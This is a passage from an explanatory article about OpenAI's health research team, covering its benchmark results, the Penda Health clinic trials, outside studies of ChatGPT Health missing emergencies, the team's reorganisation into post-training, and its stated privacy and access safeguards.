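| PhysicianBench | 46.0 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 50.0 |

OpenAI's model scores highest in all four rows from OpenAI's test, which an OpenAI model graded, and lowest of the three on PhysicianBench. A biased grader could explain this, but the tasks are also very different, and a model can easily be better at advising doctors than at operating their software. All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. Most were weakest at gathering missing information, a skill Singhal says his team has worked on.

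### The Penda Health studies

A rubric can't measure whether patients benefit, so OpenAI and Penda also tested AI Consult, a tool running on GPT-4o, in working clinics. It gave clinicians a green, yellow or red signal during a visit. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they could ignore its advice.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of its 15 Nairobi clinics. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The reviewers didn't know which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

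Installing the software alone had much less effect. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left about as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The main results come from the seven weeks that followed.

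The doctors judged written notes, however, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Labenz is therefore wrong to credit the study with better outcomes for patients in his introduction to the podcast.

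The Gates Foundation funded the follow-up trial, which had no OpenAI authors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as deaths or symptoms that didn't go away. The raw failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. But the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

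NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this as a statistically insignificant 23% decrease in failures, without mentioning that the raw failure rate rose. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result still makes a large benefit unlikely.

The quality of the notes improved again, and reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But antibiotic use in patients with fever and diagnosis of high blood pressure didn't change significantly. One reason may be that clinicians often didn't take the advice. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases.

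### Monitoring real conversations

OpenAI also runs automated monitors on real ChatGPT conversations, with privacy protections. In June 2026 the company reported that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It had released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May.

With billions of health messages a week, a drop that large is not due to chance, and a better model is the most likely explanation. But the figure is relative, so it could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. It also counts only what a monitor flagged, so it misses errors the monitor can't recognise, and a change in the questions people ask could also affect it.

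The figure also covers only factual problems, so it misses answers that are accurate but fail to send someone to hospital when they need to go. Singhal said that in OpenAI's work on sensitive mental health conversations, test results closely matched patterns in real use. This is some reason to trust the approach, although OpenAI made both measurements itself.

### Missed emergencies

The most serious outside criticism concerns emergencies. In February 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the 60-scenario test of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, and three doctors independently decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of each scenario, changing details such as the patient's race or gender, and collected 960 answers.

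ChatGPT Health missed 52% of the emergencies and overstated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the cases in between. It advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for respiratory failure and a life-threatening complication of diabetes, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. Race and gender made no significant difference. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that alerts about suicide sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and not in higher-risk ones.

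Medical Economics reported that the missed emergencies were mostly subtle, and that the chatbot's explanation sometimes mentioned the warning sign before advising the patient to wait. Answer C in the fever example makes the same mistake. A rubric catches it only if the doctors give the final recommendation enough weight.

The 52% is based on a small number of distinct cases, since emergencies were only some of the 60 scenarios. OpenAI's general position is that the product isn't for diagnosis or treatment. But Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited.

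EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* includes the objection that a single response to a static scenario is a poor test of the product, because in normal use the chatbot can ask for missing details. But UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study, in which a language model gave accurate advice on its own but did much worse when people supplied the information. Users left things out or misread the model's first reply, and the model sometimes fixated on a single term.

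ChatGPT's models have also changed several times since February. In June, OpenAI's doctors found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals than older models or doctors writing their own answers did. This is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own reviewers, so running the Mount Sinai scenarios on the current models would be a better check.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

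Two lawsuits from 2026 allege harm from ChatGPT's medical advice. The July suit concerns a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the October suit concerns advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave the engineer with epilepsy.

GPT-4o's score of 32% on HealthBench shows that the model was a weak medical adviser by OpenAI's own later standard, but the score can't show what the model told one person or whether this caused her death. HealthBench also grades one reply at a time, so it could miss a model gradually going along with a dangerous plan over many conversations, since each reply might look acceptable on its own.

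## Where the team sits inside OpenAI

OpenAI's job postings are the best public evidence of where the Health team sits in the company. In 2024 OpenAI was hiring for the team within Safety Systems. By August 2026 it was hiring within post-training, as part of an organisation called Personal AGI.

OpenAI's older job notice survives in a December 2024 copy on the job board Employbl. The newer one was on OpenAI's careers page on 21 August 2026. Both advertise research jobs on the same team.

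| | 2024 notice | 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the company | Safety Systems | Post-training, within Personal AGI |
| Methods | Human-feedback training, automated red teaming, scalable oversight | Pretraining, midtraining, reinforcement learning, post-training |
| Main output | Safer, more reliable models and reusable alignment tools | New health capabilities in frontier models |
| Evaluation | Testing methods on health data | Building tests that models have not yet mastered |
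| Experience wanted | Deep learning, especially practical alignment | An outstanding machine learning record, or depth in biomedical AI |

In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Automated red teaming uses programs to provoke bad answers before users do. Pretraining is the initial learning from bulk text. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training.

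Much of the work stayed the same. In both notices, OpenAI wants researchers to make health answers more reliable, evaluate them, and get the results into the company's main models. It also asks in both for people who don't mind unglamorous work. It mentions calibration only in the new notice, although Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that the team's early safety research already covered expressing uncertainty well.

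The new notice drops the 2024 duty to look proactively for risks in OpenAI's models and systems. It also replaces the tools for applying general alignment techniques with training environments built around real health problems. The top of the pay range has risen from $440,000 to $555,000, while the bottom is still $295,000.

A notice describes one vacancy, though, and the June 2026 alignment paper shows that the team hadn't given up safety research.

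### When the team moved

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the move, and the notices only place it between late 2024 and August 2026. HealthBench lists Johannes Heidecke, then head of Safety Systems, as an author, which suggests that the team still worked under him in May 2025. But he could have contributed without managing the team.

Another HealthBench author, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also came from the safety side. He had led Preparedness, the team that assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm. He then became an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications, as he put it in a post quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

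OpenAI moved at least one other group into post-training. In an August 2025 memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the Model Behavior team would join the larger Post Training team led by Max Schwarzer, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. Model Behavior had about 14 researchers, who shaped how the company's models interact with people. The Health team may have moved around the same time, or up to a year later.

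### The Personal AGI organization

Personal AGI trains the models that OpenAI puts into ChatGPT and sells to developers. OpenAI's job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* describes this as the last research step before release and its ideal candidate as "passionate about product-driven research". A job board posted another Personal AGI vacancy, OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), on 25 June 2026, so the organisation existed by then.

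It looks like a new name for much of the old Post Training team, because OpenAI lists its vacancies under post-training and the duties closely match TechCrunch's description of that team. A group called Personality & Model Behavior is now part of it, according to OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. Another group, Model Experience, shapes ChatGPT's default character.

The larger aim is to turn ChatGPT from a chatbot into a personalised "superassistant", according to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, OpenAI's own copy of the June notice. The organisation's focus areas include safety, factuality, personalisation, personality and "bringing agents to everyone". Health fits this plan well because advice on a new symptom depends heavily on a person's age, medicines and medical history. In OpenAI's *Using AI to Navigate Health* (2026), a recorded event from January, Nate Gross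 described the company's health launch as a step towards a "personal super assistant".

OpenAI doesn't name the head of Personal AGI in these notices. The head isn't Schwarzer, who left for Anthropic in March 2026, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026).

### The July 2026 reorganisation

Safety Systems, where the Health team started, has also been reorganised. On 10 July 2026 Wired's Maxwell Zeff reported that Heidecke was leaving OpenAI after a reorganisation of its safety and research teams. Heidecke had joined in 2021 and run Safety Systems since 2024. Chen wrote in a memo to staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

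Chen explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, points out that OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

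Other senior safety staff left that summer, including Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

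The evidence doesn't support treating the Health team's move as part of this upheaval. Personal AGI already existed in June, Zeff doesn't mention the Health team, and the team may have left Safety Systems long before Heidecke left OpenAI.

The reorganisation makes the Health team's move out of Safety Systems look like a smaller change in hindsight, because the team would now report to a research executive even if it had stayed.

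### Who builds and sells the health products

Singhal's team improves and tests the models, while other parts of OpenAI turn them into products. Software engineers in the Applied AI Engineering group do some of this product work, and OpenAI's job ads confusingly also place them on a "Health AI team". These engineers build the apps and the systems that handle medical data, meet privacy rules such as HIPAA (the US law on health records), and work with researchers and safety teams to add safeguards.

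OpenAI has three main health products:

- ChatGPT Health, for consumers, came out on 7 January 2026 with a waiting list. It lets people connect medical records, wearable devices and health apps to ChatGPT. EMARKETER has since covered a broader rollout under the name "Health in ChatGPT".
- ChatGPT for Healthcare followed on 8 January. It is a secure workspace for hospitals and other healthcare organisations, and its eight launch partners included Boston Children's Hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the hospital chain HCA.
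- ChatGPT for Clinicians was available by April 2026, when OpenAI published its score on HealthBench Professional.

Gross, whose title in January was vice president of health, and Ashley Alexander, the head of healthcare product, lead this side of the work. James Hairston, who also spoke at the January event, handles policy on health, devices and robotics.

Gross's account shows how much the products depend on the research. When Hairston asked how the high stakes had shaped ChatGPT Health, Gross began with doctors' work on the models and then turned to HealthBench. The products also influence the research team. Although his team does the research, Singhal is closely involved in getting people to use the results. He said on the podcast that putting the technology in people's hands is the best way to build trust among doctors, and that hospitals showed more interest after the January launch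 than "our team" could handle.

Above them, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken over product and almost all commercial operations by August 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a commentary that draws on reporting by The Verge. The health products therefore probably come under Brockman, while Singhal's team is in research, which is Chen's side of the company.

### What the team gains and loses

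The case for the move is that a team inside model training can improve every release. If doctors find that a model often misses the warning signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the team can add better training examples, reward the model for asking about the right symptoms, and check the next version before release. If the team only tested finished models, it could only report the problem and ask for a filter or a warning.

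The team already had at least some of this advantage before the move. In 2024, while its health researchers were still in Safety Systems, OpenAI was asking them to get their methods into "core model training". Singhal says the GPT-5 family was trained for health at every stage, and the first of those models came out in August 2025, quite possibly before the move.

Being part of Personal AGI doesn't give the team control over every model either. A separate group trains the models behind OpenAI's agents, including some in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality*. Singhal's team will also need that group's cooperation as people start to use agents to book appointments or sort through their records.

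The worry about the move is that it has made the team somewhat less independent of product goals. Personal AGI's job is to make ChatGPT something people want to use all the time, and what people want isn't always good for their health. A researcher who objects to a popular change in Safety Systems is doing that department's job, but one who does so in Personal AGI may be objecting to something close colleagues have spent months on.

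The Health team now helps train the models and also writes tests of how good they are at health. OpenAI seems aware of the temptation to train to the tests, since it asks applicants to find improvements that hold up more widely, "rather than just higher benchmark scores". But the team's dual role still makes outside tests more important.

Still, the health researchers in Safety Systems also had the job of launching safety improvements in OpenAI's products. Even then, they don't seem to have had the final say on releases. By the time Quiñonero Candela joined the healthcare team, OpenAI had put "all governance" of safety under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, a spokesperson told Obsolete.

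The move was probably good for the average health answer. Better training can fix most mistakes in ordinary medical conversations, and OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to fix them. The danger is in the rarer case where a fix would make ChatGPT less popular or delay a release, because none of the notices gives the Health team the power to insist on it.

### Safeguards against commercial pressure

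Singhal addressed some of this pressure on the podcast in February 2026, when he described three protections in ChatGPT Health. He said OpenAI wanted "a clear separation" between its health work and the company's other incentives.

One protection is the absence of advertising, though Singhal ruled ads out only for the time being. Labenz had asked about drug companies, which advertise heavily in the United States. Patients who saw a drug ad next to advice about their condition would have reason to doubt the advice, even if the advertiser had no influence on ChatGPT's answers.

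Under the second protection, OpenAI doesn't use connected health data to train foundation models, the large general models behind its products. Singhal said this was because the models were already good enough that this data wasn't the most important way to improve them, and because people would be more willing to connect their records if they didn't have to trade privacy for usefulness. ChatGPT Health also encrypts health data separately and keeps it apart from a user's other conversations.

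As Singhal worded it, the training promise applies to data that people connect to ChatGPT Health. It doesn't clearly cover a blood test pasted into an ordinary chat, which is how people were using ChatGPT for health before January 2026. Singhal was also open to eventually letting patients give additional consent for their data to help improve models and medical research. That would be compatible with the current promise if people really had a choice, but it shows that the policy could change.

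The third protection is free access. Singhal said ChatGPT Health would give every user free use of a reasoning model, without rate limits. No other part of ChatGPT offered this at the time. Without it, people who can't pay might get a weaker model or run out of messages while describing their symptoms. Free access is the most expensive of the three protections to keep, and Singhal acknowledged that there would be "some limits to how far we can go".

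He made these commitments while ChatGPT Health still had a waiting list, and OpenAI has changed a lot since. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, stepped down in July, and Brockman has taken over most of the commercial side. Parekh reports that the company is aiming to go public in 2027. This doesn't mean OpenAI has dropped the safeguards, but they are company policies that it can revise, so anyone thinking of connecting their medical records should check the current terms first.
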